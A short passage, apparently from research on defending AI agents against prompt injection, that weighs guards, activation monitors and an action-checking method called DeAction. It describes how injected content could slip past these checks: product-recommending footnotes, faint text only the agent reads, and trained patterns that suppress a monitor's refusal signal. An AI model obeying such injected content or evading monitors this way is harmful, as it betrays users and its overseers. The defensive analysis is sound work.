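Using a guard and a monitor together would still leave gaps. A guard would find nothing openly hostile in a footnote that recommends another product, and monitors that look for signs of refusal may miss it too. The agent could be able to read very faint text that the guard cannot, and then only the monitor could catch it. A pattern trained to survive shifts could also suppress the signal that the monitor uses, as the compliance frame suppressed the refusal direction.

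DeAction compares each action with the user's task, so it does not need to find the hostile content. This could catch an agent that forwards an email the user did not ask it to forward, wherever the instruction was. It would be less useful when the agent was supposed to buy something and picks the wrong product, because the purchase itself fits the task.
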